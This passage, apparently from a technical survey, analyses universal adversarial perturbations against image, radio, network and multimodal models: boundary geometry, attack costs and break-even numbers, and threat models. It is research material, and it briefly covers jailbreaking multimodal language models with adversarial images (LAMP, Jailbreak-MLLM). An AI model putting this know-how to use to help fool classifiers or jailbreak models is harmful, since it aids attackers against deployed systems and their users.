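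| A separate push for each | −3 | +3 | 3.05 | 2 of 2 |

The shared perturbation makes the negative image harder to misclassify, raising the probability of its correct class from 0.88 to 0.999. If the classes are balanced, no fixed perturbation can fool more than half of the images that this model classifies correctly.

The maximum fooling rate rises with the number of classes. In a linear model with many classes, a fixed δ adds a fixed amount to each class's score. Let t be the class that gains most. An image already labelled t keeps its label, because t already had the highest score and gains at least as much as every other class. Any other image changes its label if t's gain over the other classes is large enough. The maximum fooling rate is therefore 1 minus the share of images labelled t. With balanced classes, that is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

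Universal perturbations push many classes towards the same few labels, even though deep networks aren't linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from class i to class j whenever the perturbation gave most images of class i the label j. The graph fell into separate groups, and in each group most arrows pointed to a single label. The algorithm doesn't use target labels, so these dominant labels weren't chosen in advance. The researchers suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

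### Shared directions in CaffeNet

If the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools most images. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, as in the linear example, so this noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, where d is the number of pixel values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the noise's ℓ2 norm at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. Since √d is about 390, a typical image would be about 50 from the boundary.

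The universal perturbation for CaffeNet has a length of 2,000, about 40 times the length of the smallest perturbation that changes a typical image's label and a tenth the length of the noise. If the boundary is flat, a pattern of this length changes the label when its component towards the boundary is at least 1/40 of its length. Finding one pattern that does this for most images is much easier than finding one that points straight at every boundary, but a random pattern of this length still falls far short.

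To find out whether the boundaries have related orientations, the researchers computed the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier for each of many validation images. Each perturbation points at a right angle to the boundary, along its normal. They put these normals in a matrix, much as Kamath and colleagues did with 64 perturbations, and calculated its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions.

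For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie on one line and only one singular value is above zero. For random vectors, the singular values fall slowly. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, so a few directions account for most of the normals.

The researchers then tested whether these directions could fool the network on new images. They took the 100 most important ones and chose a random vector from the subspace they span, which contains every combination of the 100. All three perturbations below have an ℓ2 norm of 2,000:

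| Perturbation | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 10% |
| Random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Computed universal perturbation | 85% |

A rough calculation shows why the subspace helps so much. A random vector of length 2,000 typically has a component of about 2,000/390 ≈ 5 along any given normal. If the vector and the normal both lie in a subspace with 100 dimensions, the component is about 2,000/√100 = 200. A typical image is about 50 from the boundary, so a component of 5 is far too small to cross it, while 200 is more than enough. Ordinary random vectors still fool 10% of images, presumably because some images are much closer to the boundary. Random vectors from the subspace fool only 38% of images, partly because the component points away from the boundary for about half of them.

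The algorithm does better because its perturbation points in a particular direction instead of a random one. Simpler ways of choosing a direction fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation at comparable lengths. The researchers tried adding one image's FGSM or DeepFool perturbation to all the others, adding the sum of many separate perturbations, and adding the average ImageNet image.

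An image can also be close to the boundary in many directions at once. This makes it easier for one perturbation to fool many images, because it doesn't have to match each image's most vulnerable direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close to a given image. They found 50 for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. On an ordinary network, moving the images by an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) along the closest direction reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9%. Moving them the same distance along the tenth direction reduced it to 10.5%.

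### Flat and curved boundaries

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) presents two mathematical models based on the geometric evidence. One treats the boundary near each image as flat, and the other includes its curvature. In both models, every image is the same distance from the boundary, and that distance is the unit of length.

#### The flat model

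Suppose that all the normals lie in a subspace with m dimensions. The flat model then guarantees a vector v, no longer than

√(e · m) / δ₀,

such that adding either v or −v changes the label of all but a share δ₀ of images. Here e is about 2.718. (If the normals lie only partly in the subspace, the bound is slightly larger.) The proof picks v at random from the subspace, much as in the CaffeNet test.

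With m = 100 and δ₀ = 0.2, the bound is about 82 times the distance to the boundary. For CaffeNet, where that distance is roughly 50, the bound is about 4,100, or about twice the length of the perturbation that fooled 85% of images.

Under the theorem, the attacker can also choose the sign separately for each image. If v or −v works on 80% of images, the theorem guarantees only that one of the two, used as a fixed pattern, works on at least 40%. The flat model fits linear classifiers well. With L classes, their normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, so the required length grows like √(L − 1). For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the researchers conclude that the flat model can't fully explain how vulnerable these networks are.

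#### The curved model

Positive curvature here means the boundary bends around the image. Suppose the region with the image's label is a disc of radius 50, and the image is 1 unit inside the edge. The shortest way out is 1 unit straight towards the edge. A sideways move, at a right angle to that path, also leaves the disc after about 10 units in either direction. If the edge were straight, a sideways move would never cross it.

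The sideways move is ten times as long, but the same vector works on every image whose boundary curves this way along it, even if the normals point in unrelated directions. The vector also works with either sign, so the attacker can add one fixed pattern to every image.

The theorem for this model assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image has a curvature of at least κ along most directions. It then guarantees a universal perturbation no longer than

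√(2 ln(2/δ₀) / m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The perturbation changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ₀ − β of images, where β is the largest fraction of directions in the subspace that can lack the required curvature. For example, with κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ₀ = 0.2, the bound is about 31 times the distance to the boundary. The second term accounts for 10 of the 31, which is the length of the sideways move in the example. Adding dimensions makes the bound smaller here because the attacker has more curved directions to choose from. In the flat model, it makes the bound larger because the normals vary more.

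#### Testing the predictions

Under both models, random vectors from the right subspace should fool many images. That subspace contains the boundary's normals in the flat model and the directions of shared positive curvature in the curved model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two subspaces on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the curved model's subspace from 100 training images by averaging the matrices that describe how the boundary bends near each image, then taking the directions with the largest average curvature.

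Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The original algorithm reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images, and random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network on far fewer images. The curved subspace contains many perturbations that work, which explains why the algorithm can find several universal perturbations that point in very different directions.

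The researchers also drew cross-sections of the boundary along universal perturbations from the original algorithm, for both LeNet and CaffeNet. The boundary curved strongly around the images in these directions, although the algorithm does not use curvature, and was almost flat along random directions. The curved model is therefore compatible with the success of FGSM, which depends on the loss being nearly linear. A boundary can be flat in most directions and still curve sharply in a few, and curvature affects a short step towards a nearby boundary less than it affects a long universal perturbation.

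More recent measurements support part of this account. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curved more in the directions where it came closest to an image than in random directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and farther from the images. However, the average curvature near images tended to be negative in ordinary networks, so the boundary bent away from the image more than around it.

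This doesn't contradict the 2017 result, because a boundary can bend away from the image on average and still bend around it in a few shared directions. Paiton and colleagues chose their directions separately for each image, so they did not test the shared ones. They also criticise the earlier papers for using several different curvature formulas without deriving them. The 2017 formula leaves out a division by the length of the gradient. At any one point, this changes the size of the curvature but not its sign, so the finding about shared directions is probably more reliable than the exact values.

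### Directions that work up to sign

The curved model assumes the shape of the boundary. Other theoretical work derives a shared direction from the network itself or from how it learns.

#### Random networks

For random ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues mention an input-independent direction, a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ, which is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each taken with the sign of its output weight.

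This direction works because the ReLU of a number z equals z/2 + |z|/2, so the network is the sum of a linear function and a part containing the absolute values. The linear function's weight vector points exactly along this direction, so a step along it changes the linear part by the same amount for every image. The absolute-value part hardly changes, because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.

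In a wide network, the output changes by about 0.5 per unit of distance along the shared direction, compared with about 0.71 along the image's own gradient. The shared step therefore has to be about 40% longer. This increase is small, but the network has random weights and only two classes, so we can't infer from it how large the increase is for a trained image classifier.

#### Trained networks and clustered data

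*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for trained networks. The data form q clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, of any width, and is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

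If training reaches a low enough loss, the network converges towards one that classifies new examples accurately but is vulnerable to perturbations along a single direction z, the sum of the centres of the positive clusters minus the sum of the centres of the negative ones. Subtracting a suitable multiple of z from a positive example, or adding it to a negative one, almost always changes the predicted label. If each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters, the required length is at most a constant times √(d/q). Frei and colleagues also construct a network that classifies the same data accurately and can only be fooled by perturbations longer than √d/8, so the weakness is not inevitable on this data.

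In a simple case with d = 10,000, q = 100, exactly perpendicular centres and no noise, each centre has length 100. A linear classifier that adds up the centres with their class signs can score every centre as +1 or −1. A perturbation along z uses all 100 centres at once, so a length of √(d/q) = 10 is enough to bring the score to zero. The robust network instead has one hidden unit per cluster, and each unit responds only to examples near its own centre. Bringing its output to zero takes a perturbation of length 50 against the one active unit. Frei and colleagues show that the trained networks resemble the linear classifier in remaining sensitive to the directions of all the clusters.

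*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains how this sensitivity develops. It proves that, in a similar problem, ordinary gradient descent with a finite number of steps leads each hidden unit to learn roughly the average of the cluster centres in its class. These averages are enough to classify clean examples, but they make all the clusters in a class vulnerable to perturbations in the same direction. When the researchers trained the network to identify individual clusters instead of classes, each unit learned a single centre, and the resulting two-class classifier resisted perturbations of length up to a constant times √d.

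They found a similar benefit in practice, where ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10's ten original labels resisted PGD better than networks trained on two merged classes when both solved the same two-class task. The theorem describes a much more extreme setting than image classification. It requires the number of input values, d, to be at least of the order of q¹⁰, where q is the number of clusters. With ten clusters and a constant of 1, d would have to be about 10 billion.

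#### How universal is the direction?

In both theories, the attacker must choose the perturbation's sign for each input. Frei and colleagues move an example x with class y to x − yz, and call the perturbation independent of the input "up to sign". Bubeck and colleagues give the step the opposite sign to the network's output. Choosing the sign from the predicted class takes a forward pass but no gradient.

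This is weaker than a universal perturbation in the strict sense. In the linear version of the cluster example, subtracting z from every image fools the classifier on the positive examples but pushes the negative ones further into their own class. With balanced classes, the fooling rate is 50%. The theories therefore explain why different images share a vulnerable direction, but they don't show that one pattern with a fixed sign can fool a network on most images. The curved model does show this if the boundary has the curvature it assumes. In networks with many classes, a perturbation can also exceed the 50% limit by pushing images towards a few dominant labels.

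### How much larger?

Shafahi and colleagues note that on undefended ImageNet networks, perturbations computed separately for each image often reduce accuracy considerably at ε = 2, whereas work on universal perturbations has generally used ε = 10. The second budget is five times the first, but both are common choices rather than the smallest values that would work.

The estimate for CaffeNet was much higher, about 40, because it compares the universal perturbation with the smallest perturbation that fools each image separately, both measured in the ℓ2 norm. FGSM with ε = 2 produces perturbations with ℓ2 norms of up to 776, about 15 times the typical distance to the boundary. How much larger a universal perturbation must be therefore depends heavily on which single-image attack it is compared with.

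A universal perturbation limited to the same size as per-image perturbations fools the classifier on fewer images. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared the two attacks on a detector of AI-generated images. Separate perturbations made 78% of synthetic images pass as real, while one universal perturbation did so for 34.5%.

The gap between universal and per-image attacks can be much wider on a network trained to resist attacks. Shafahi and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, and a universal perturbation with ε = 8 reduced its accuracy only from 87.25% to 86.1%. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, 20 steps of PGD with the same budget reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same network to 45.8%. On an ordinary network, the universal perturbation reduced accuracy to 9.2%, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes.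 Separate perturbations could hardly reduce it much further, so a budget large enough for the universal attack to succeed almost every time also hides most of the difference between the two attacks.

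## How large is the cost gap, and when does a universal perturbation repay its cost?

A universal perturbation takes far more computation to find than a perturbation for one image, but the attacker runs the search only once. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which concerns systems that recognise a radio transmitter by small irregularities in its signal, stresses this advantage over FGSM and PGD. The number of images an attacker must perturb before the universal perturbation saves computation overall depends mostly on which single-image attack it replaces.

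### Costs before and during an attack

| Attack | Gradient evaluations beforehand | Gradient evaluations per attacked image | Sample images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 1 | None | ε = 2 to 16 |
| Ten-step PGD | 0 | 10 | None | ε = 8 |
| One Carlini–Wagner run | 0 | About 100 | None | Smallest change found |
| AutoAttack | 0 | About 4,150 | None | ε = 8 |
| Singular vector of 64 gradients | 64 | 0 | 64 | 4% to 14% of the average image's ℓ2 norm |
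| Universal pattern for pathology models | 9,000 | 0 | 900 | ε = 20 |
| Universal, stochastic gradient | 50,000 | 0 | 5,000 | ε = 10 |
| Universal, without real images (PSP-UAP) | Up to 100,000 | 0 | None | ε = 10 |
| Universal, for multi-image language models (*LAMP*) | 340,000 | 0 | 17,000 | ε = 12 |
| Universal, original algorithm | Up to about 1.5 million | 0 | 5,000 | ε = 10 |

For most of the universal attacks, the second column gives the number of sample images multiplied by the number of passes over them. The last row is an upper limit. It assumes about 30 backward passes of DeepFool on each of 50,000 image visits, but the algorithm skips images that the pattern already fools.

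Using fewer sample images doesn't necessarily save computation. Shafahi and colleagues made more passes over smaller collections, so their searches took 50,000 gradient evaluations with either 500 or 5,000 images. Extra images can also add computation without improving the result. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, a pattern computed from 100,000 images worked no better than one computed from 900. At ten passes each, the larger set would take a million gradient evaluations instead of 9,000.

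### The break-even number

Suppose the attacker has M sample images and makes T passes over them, with one gradient evaluation per image per pass. Finding the universal pattern then costs MT gradient evaluations, and adding it to new images costs almost nothing. A single-image attack that uses k gradient evaluations costs kN for N images. The two totals are equal when kN = MT, so the break-even number is

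N* = MT/k.

With 5,000 images and ten passes, MT is 50,000. The last column below gives the result as video time at 30 frames per second, assuming the attacker perturbs every frame.

| Single-image attack | k | Break-even number | Length of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 50,000 | 28 minutes |
| Ten-step PGD | 10 | 5,000 | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| 100-step attack | 100 | 500 | 17 seconds |
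| AutoAttack | About 4,150 | About 12 | 0.4 seconds |

ImageNet's standard validation set contains 50,000 images, so running FGSM once on each image takes 50,000 gradient evaluations, the same number as finding one universal pattern for the set.

#### Adjusting for success rates

The formula treats both attacks as equally successful. If the single-image attack succeeds on a share s₁ of images and the universal one on a share s₂, it is fairer to compare the cost per fooled image. For the single-image attack, that cost is k/s₁ however many images there are. For the universal attack it is MT/(s₂N), which falls as N grows. Setting the two equal gives

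N* = MTs₁/(ks₂).

If a ten-step attack fools every image and the universal pattern fools 80%, the break-even number rises from 5,000 to 6,250.

For FGSM, adjusting for success rates can instead lower the break-even number of images. On Inception v3, FGSM removed at most about 47 percentage points of accuracy in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, and the universal pattern of Shafahi and colleagues removed about 58. If we treat these losses as success rates and assume that the search for the universal pattern took 50,000 gradient evaluations, the break-even number falls to about 41,000.

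On a network that resists attacks, the adjustment can greatly increase the break-even number. Shafahi and colleagues made 400 updates with batches of 128 images, or 51,200 gradient evaluations, to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples. The simple formula gives a break-even number of 2,560 against 20-step PGD. But in the earlier comparison, the universal pattern lowered accuracy by 1.15 points, while PGD lowered it by about 41.5. Adjusting for this difference raises the break-even number to about 92,000.

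Neither formula includes the size of the perturbation. An attacker limited to ε = 2 instead of the usual 10 would have to calculate N* using the universal pattern's success rate at ε = 2. That rate is probably much lower, which would raise N*.

### The shortcut with 64 gradients

The singular-vector method of Kamath and colleagues nearly closes the gap with FGSM. With M = 64 and T = 1, the break-even number is 64 against FGSM and 6.4 against a ten-step attack. Against a 100-step attack it is below one, so the universal pattern takes less computation even for a single image. The matrix calculation adds little computation. Comparing every pair of 64 gradients with 150,528 entries each takes about 0.6 billion multiplications, while one forward pass through VGG-16 takes about 15 billion.

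The success rate is the problem. The table below uses the VGG-16 fooling rates for the version of the method that starts from FGSM perturbations, and an assumed fooling rate of 65% for FGSM itself.

| Length of the pattern, relative to the average image | Fooling rate | Break-even number against FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 416 |
| 7.1% | 17% | 245 |
| 14.2% | 31% | 134 |

These numbers are still far below 50,000. But the first row is misleading because its pattern works no better than random noise, which requires no gradients.

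Kamath and colleagues found that patterns computed from 128 or 1,024 images were no better than those from 64. They prove that, if there is a clear gap between the most important direction and the next, the number of images needed to estimate the top direction grows in proportion to (log d)/λ. Here d is the number of pixel values and λ is the average squared alignment between that direction and the separate perturbations. Going from CIFAR-10's 3,072 values to 150,528 raises log d by only about half, so a small sample is still enough if the perturbations share a strong common direction. If they don't, λ is small and more images are needed, but the direction is of little use to the attacker anyway.

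### Running times for image classifiers

Gradient counts leave out how fast a computer can process them, so measured times are a useful check. Shafahi and colleagues timed the original algorithm and their stochastic-gradient method on the same 5,000 images for ten passes:

| Network | Original algorithm | Stochastic gradient | Ratio | Stochastic-gradient time per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) | 9,856 s | 482 s | 20 | 9.6 ms |
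| VGG-16 | 6,076 s | 953 s | 6 | 19.1 ms |

The last column divides the stochastic-gradient time by 50,000, so it includes loading images and other overheads. The original algorithm took about 197 milliseconds per visit on InceptionV1, about 20 times as long as one gradient evaluation in the stochastic-gradient method. On VGG-16 it took about 122 milliseconds, about six times as long. Part of the difference comes from DeepFool's many backward passes. Another part arises because the original algorithm must process one image at a time, and a graphics card works much more efficiently on a batch.

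If FGSM also runs in batches at 9.6 milliseconds per gradient, it can attack 50,000 images in the 482 seconds that the stochastic-gradient search takes on InceptionV1. In the time that the original universal algorithm takes, FGSM can attack about a million images on InceptionV1 and about 319,000 on VGG-16. The original algorithm therefore saved time only when its perturbation was used on a very large number of images. It also reduced accuracy less than the stochastic-gradient method did. On InceptionV1 it took 340 seconds for each point of accuracy it removed, compared with about ten seconds for the stochastic-gradient method.

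Dai and Shu measured the time to reach a chosen fooling rate instead of the time for a fixed number of passes. On DenseNet-121, the original algorithm took about 5,100 seconds to reach 60%, and their Fast-UAP took about 1,500. Fast-UAP therefore lowers any break-even number based on running time by a factor of 3.4. The original algorithm never reached 80% on VGG-16, VGG-19 or ResNeXt-101, so running it longer would not have helped an attacker who needed that rate.

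These searches no longer take long on ordinary image classifiers. If the recent ResNet-34 timings cover 1,000 images, each gradient takes 2.1 milliseconds, and 50,000 evaluations would take less than two minutes.

Larger models increase the time again. The pathology attack took about 13 minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card for its 9,000 gradient evaluations, or 87 milliseconds each. A larger model would also slow a single-image attack, so model size has little effect on the comparison. The universal attack breaks even at 9,000 images against a one-gradient attack and at 90 images against a 100-step attack. Adjusting for success raises these numbers by about 14%, because separate perturbations reduced accuracy from 97.37% to zero, while the universal perturbation reduced it to 12.27% on new images.

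### Language models and data with constraints

To attack models that process images and text together, an attacker can either train a generator to produce the universal pattern or optimise the pattern directly. In *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that direct optimisation was 23 times faster and gave a stronger attack.

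The search can still be long. *LAMP* made 20 passes over 17,000 training samples, each with several images and a text prompt. This took 48 GPU hours on A100 cards, or about half a second per sample per pass. Once the patterns were ready, making an adversarial example took 0.5 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for Jailbreak-MLLM, which optimises each image separately.

Here the universal attack also has a cost per example, so the formula needs a small change. If the search takes U seconds, and each example takes c₁ seconds with the single-image attack and c₂ with the universal one, then

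N* = U/(c₁ − c₂).

For *LAMP*, the break-even number is 172,800/(600 − 0.5), or about 288 examples, assuming both timings are for one card. Accounting for success rates lowers it further. On the model used to compute the patterns, *LAMP* compares its own attack with Jailbreak-MLLM twice on the same benchmark, and the rates differ between the two comparisons. Its own attack scores 73.43% against 54.68% for Jailbreak-MLLM in the first, and 70.32% against 44.45% in the second. The break-even number is about 215 with the first pair of rates and about 182 with the second.

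This comparison favours the universal attack, because Jailbreak-MLLM is slow and was designed for a different goal, making a model give harmful answers. A one-gradient attack on the same model would add only about half a second per example, so the 48-hour search would save time only after roughly 340,000 examples.

The fastest universal searches were run on data other than images. In a loan application, an attacker can't change debt, income and the ratio between them independently, because a simple check would reveal the mismatch. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) presents CAPX, a method for finding universal perturbations that respect such constraints. On loan data, two sets of network traffic and sensor readings from two water plants, CAPX took between 2.6 and 18.5 seconds, while the original universal algorithm and ConAML, an earlier method for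 constrained data, took between 284 and 883 seconds.

CAPX finished so quickly because the networks are small and it can process all 400 sample inputs in parallel, whereas the two older methods go through them one by one. The planned number of steps has little to do with the difference in speed. Nishad and colleagues gave the older methods up to 30 rounds with 20 inner steps per input, and gave CAPX 600 steps to match, which comes to 240,000 gradient evaluations across the 400 inputs.

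A version of the method for single inputs ran for up to 300 steps. By gradient count, the universal attack breaks even with it at 240,000/300 = 800 inputs. By running time, it breaks even much sooner. On one of the water-plant datasets, 300 steps at 6.1 milliseconds each take about 1.8 seconds, and the universal search took 2.6 seconds, so the universal attack would take less total time from the second input onward. This comparison overstates the universal attack's speed advantage, because the researchers timed the single-input attacks on an ordinary processor, without the parallel computation that makes CAPX fast. Still, it shows that a universal search can take hundreds of times as many gradient evaluations as a single-input attack and finish in a similar time.

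On that dataset, the universal perturbation still succeeded less often than the single-input version, on 49.6% of new inputs compared with 91.2%. The original universal algorithm, which ignores the constraints, succeeded on none of the new inputs on four of the five datasets. In those cases s₂ = 0, so no amount of reusing the perturbation can make up for the work of finding it.

### Generators that make a new perturbation for each input

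Some attacks train a generator G in advance and still adapt the perturbation to each input. Unlike the generators of universal patterns, G takes the input x and outputs a perturbation for it. After training, each perturbation requires one forward pass through G and no gradient of the target model.

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, built such a generator for time series, such as records of household power use, with two classes. During training the perturbation is

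δ = ε · tanh(G(x)),

where tanh is a smooth function that keeps every value between −1 and 1. The target model stays fixed. Backpropagation runs through it to the generator, whose parameters change so that the target prefers the wrong class. Once training is over, the attack replaces tanh with the sign function, so every value changes by the full ε, as in FGSM.

Across three datasets and three target models, the average fooling rates were 48% for FGSM, 71% for the generator and 80% for ten-step iterative FGSM. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the generator, because the researchers report the best result from several generator designs for each target. The generator still has an advantage over a universal pattern when there are only two classes, because it can push inputs of the two classes in opposite directions.

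The computation required also falls between the other two cases. Baronov and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes, which is at most 36,000 gradient evaluations of the target on the dataset with 180 training examples, although performance usually levelled off within 10 to 100 passes. Let g be the computation for one forward pass through the generator, measured in gradient evaluations of the target. The break-even number is then 36,000/(k − g). If g is 0.45, this gives about 65,000 inputs compared with FGSM and 3,800 compared with a ten-step attack, not counting the generator's own training passes. A generator so large that g is above 1 always requires more computation than FGSM, however many inputs it is used on.

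A second version needs much less access to the target. It runs an iterative attack once on every training input, stores the perturbations and trains the generator to imitate them (distillation). With n training inputs and a ten-step attack, this takes 10n gradient evaluations of the target. If the target is so large that the generator's own compute is negligible, the break-even number against the same ten-step attack is n. A generator that imitates a weak attack will usually be weak too. Small training sets also hurt performance. On the dataset with only 50 training examples, some generators did much worse than the attack they imitated.

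FGSM can also be made partly reusable. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass by predicting the gradient from the network's internal activations. On language models, this raised the number of successful attacks per second by 532%, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded.

An attacker can also divide the inputs into groups and compute one pattern for each. The pathology researchers did this for nine types of tissue. On new images of the intended type, accuracy fell to 29.8%, a weaker result than the 12.27% from their single universal pattern. The two attacks used different losses, so this doesn't show that grouping is less effective in general. Grouping also requires the attacker to know the type of tissue in advance and to run nine searches to cover every type.

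### When are single-image attacks the cheaper choice?

Single-image attacks take little computation when the attacker can compute gradients, the network has no special defence and the number of images stays below the break-even number. For a universal search that takes 50,000 gradient evaluations, the break-even number is 5,000 images for a ten-step attack and 50,000 for FGSM.

The limit drops quickly when each image takes more work. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compares attacks that include two with 360 queries to the target model per image. If a query costs 45% of a gradient evaluation, a universal search of 50,000 evaluations would break even after about 310 images. The real number would be lower still, because these attacks also run a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The query count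 alone is a poor guide to their running time, since one of the two was at least 4.5 times as fast as the other. The only methods faster than that one were two variants of FGSM. (An attacker without gradients would have to compute the universal pattern on another model, which changes its success rate.)

Changes to the target model can favor per-image attacks, because an attacker who recomputes the universal pattern for every new version must repeat the search each time. The break-even number then applies to each version separately. Suppose a company replaces its classifier every week and an attacker perturbs 1,000 images a week. FGSM takes 1,000 gradient evaluations a week, a ten-step attack takes 10,000, a 100-step attack takes 100,000, and a new universal pattern takes 50,000. The universal pattern saves computation only compared with the 100-step attack. If an old pattern still works on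 the new version, or someone else has already published one, the attacker can skip the search and use less computation than FGSM needs for a single image.

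## Which attackers can use which attack?

Comparing the resources that the attacks need assumes that attackers can choose freely between them, but many can't. An attacker without the model's parameters can't compute the gradient that FGSM needs, and someone printing a sticker doesn't have access to the photographs that a camera will later take of it.

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Four questions do most to decide between a single-image and a universal attack:

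1. What does the attacker know about the model?
2. Does the attacker see the input before the model classifies it?
3. How long does the attacker have to change it?
4. How many inputs does the attacker need to change?

| Knowledge of the model | Sees the input first? | Time per input | Number of inputs | Most suitable attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes | Minutes | One or a few | PGD or Carlini–Wagner |
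| Parameters | Yes | Milliseconds | Below the break-even number | FGSM |
| Parameters | Yes | Milliseconds or more | Above the break-even number | Universal perturbation |
| Parameters | No, or too late | None | Any | Universal perturbation or printed patch |
| Outputs only | Yes | Minutes | A few | Query-based attack on each image |
| Outputs only | No, or too late | None | Any | Patch or universal pattern found through queries |
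| Neither | Yes | Milliseconds or more | A few | FGSM or PGD on a substitute model |
| Neither | No, or too late | None | Any | Universal perturbation from a substitute model |

NIST's 2025 taxonomy fully covers only the first of these questions. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and universal perturbations under white-box evasion, along with physical attacks such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. Transfer between models has a separate heading.

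An FGSM attacker needs a model and the image at the moment of the attack, while someone who already has a universal perturbation can use it without a model or further computation.

### One stored image

Suppose an attacker has the parameters of a classifier that screens uploaded pictures, and wants to get one picture past it. The picture is on the attacker's own computer, so there is no hurry. The attacker can run ten gradient steps, check the label, and try more steps or another loss if that fails. The attacker also has time to look for a smaller perturbation, or to aim for the particular label that the system lets through.

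A universal pattern is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to fool the classifier on one picture. It usually has to be larger than a perturbation made for that picture, and it may still fail or produce a label the attacker can't use. Its only advantage is that the attacker may already have one.

Attacks on intrusion detectors, which look for malicious network traffic, are more like this case than they seem. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a neural network that labels records of network connections as benign or malicious. They had full access to the model and worked offline on recorded traffic from a public dataset. The attack could change five of the 76 values in each record: the duration and, for each direction, the number of packets and their total size. It then recalculated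 eight others that depend on these, such as packets per second.

With a budget of 3% to 4% of each value's range, the best universal pattern hid about 90% of the malicious connections, while FGSM and the basic iterative method hid about 40%. So a successful perturbation within the budget exists for about 90% of the connections, and the two single-input attacks failed to find many of them. The choice of loss probably explains much of the gap. The single-input attacks used cross-entropy, and a universal pattern that Zhang and colleagues computed with cross-entropy also hid only about 40%.

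They recommend universal patterns partly because an attack on live traffic leaves little time. But an attacker who writes the malicious traffic already knows what it contains and can prepare each connection in advance. For them, a universal pattern mainly saves work when they have many connections to hide. The experiment also changed records rather than packets. Its rules keep the values consistent with one another but don't ensure that the altered connection would still carry out the attack.

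### A live signal

Radio gives a clearer example of an attacker with no time. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* concerns LoRa, a low-power radio technology for connected devices. The classifier identifies a transmitter from the preamble, a series of eight identical signals, called chirps, at the start of each packet. In the experiment, each chirp lasts about one millisecond, so the preamble lasts about eight.

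FGSM needs the complete input before it can compute a gradient. By the time the attacker has received all eight chirps, the legitimate receiver has them too, so the attacker can no longer alter them, even with a faster computer. The researchers also call FGSM and PGD impractical here.

An attacker can prepare a universal pattern in advance but still has to transmit it at the right moment. The researchers assumed that the attacker uses the first two chirps to synchronise with the packet and loses up to another millisecond to delays. The pattern therefore misses between a quarter and just over a third of the preamble. It fooled the classifier less often than a complete, perfectly aligned pattern, but more often than one transmitted continuously without synchronising. Raising the power made up for much of the loss.

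In the most demanding test, the attacker had no access to the target network or any of its devices, and computed the pattern on a different type of network with different transmitters. The pattern still made the classifier mislabel 81.7% of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%), although its power was only about 1.6% of the signal's. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect.

The packets came from real devices, two metres from the receiver in an office. But the researchers added the pattern on a computer, after the receiver had processed the signal, so the test leaves out any distortion the pattern would pick up travelling through the air.

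The pattern also needs more power than separate perturbations. At a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, and with full access to the target, FGSM and PGD fooled two of the networks on nearly every packet, while the universal pattern fooled them on about 80% and 60% of packets. With more power, its success rate levelled off at 90%, because the classifier attributed every packet to the same one of ten devices, which was correct for that device's own packets.

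Attackers can use FGSM on some live streams. An attacker whose software sits between a video camera and the classifier receives each complete frame and may be able to delay it for a few milliseconds. That could be enough time to compute one gradient on a small network, though probably not a hundred.

### A pattern that is there before the camera

A pattern on a physical object has to work in images that the camera hasn't taken yet. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested such patterns in CARLA, a driving simulator. They attacked three models that receive camera images and recommend a driving action in words.

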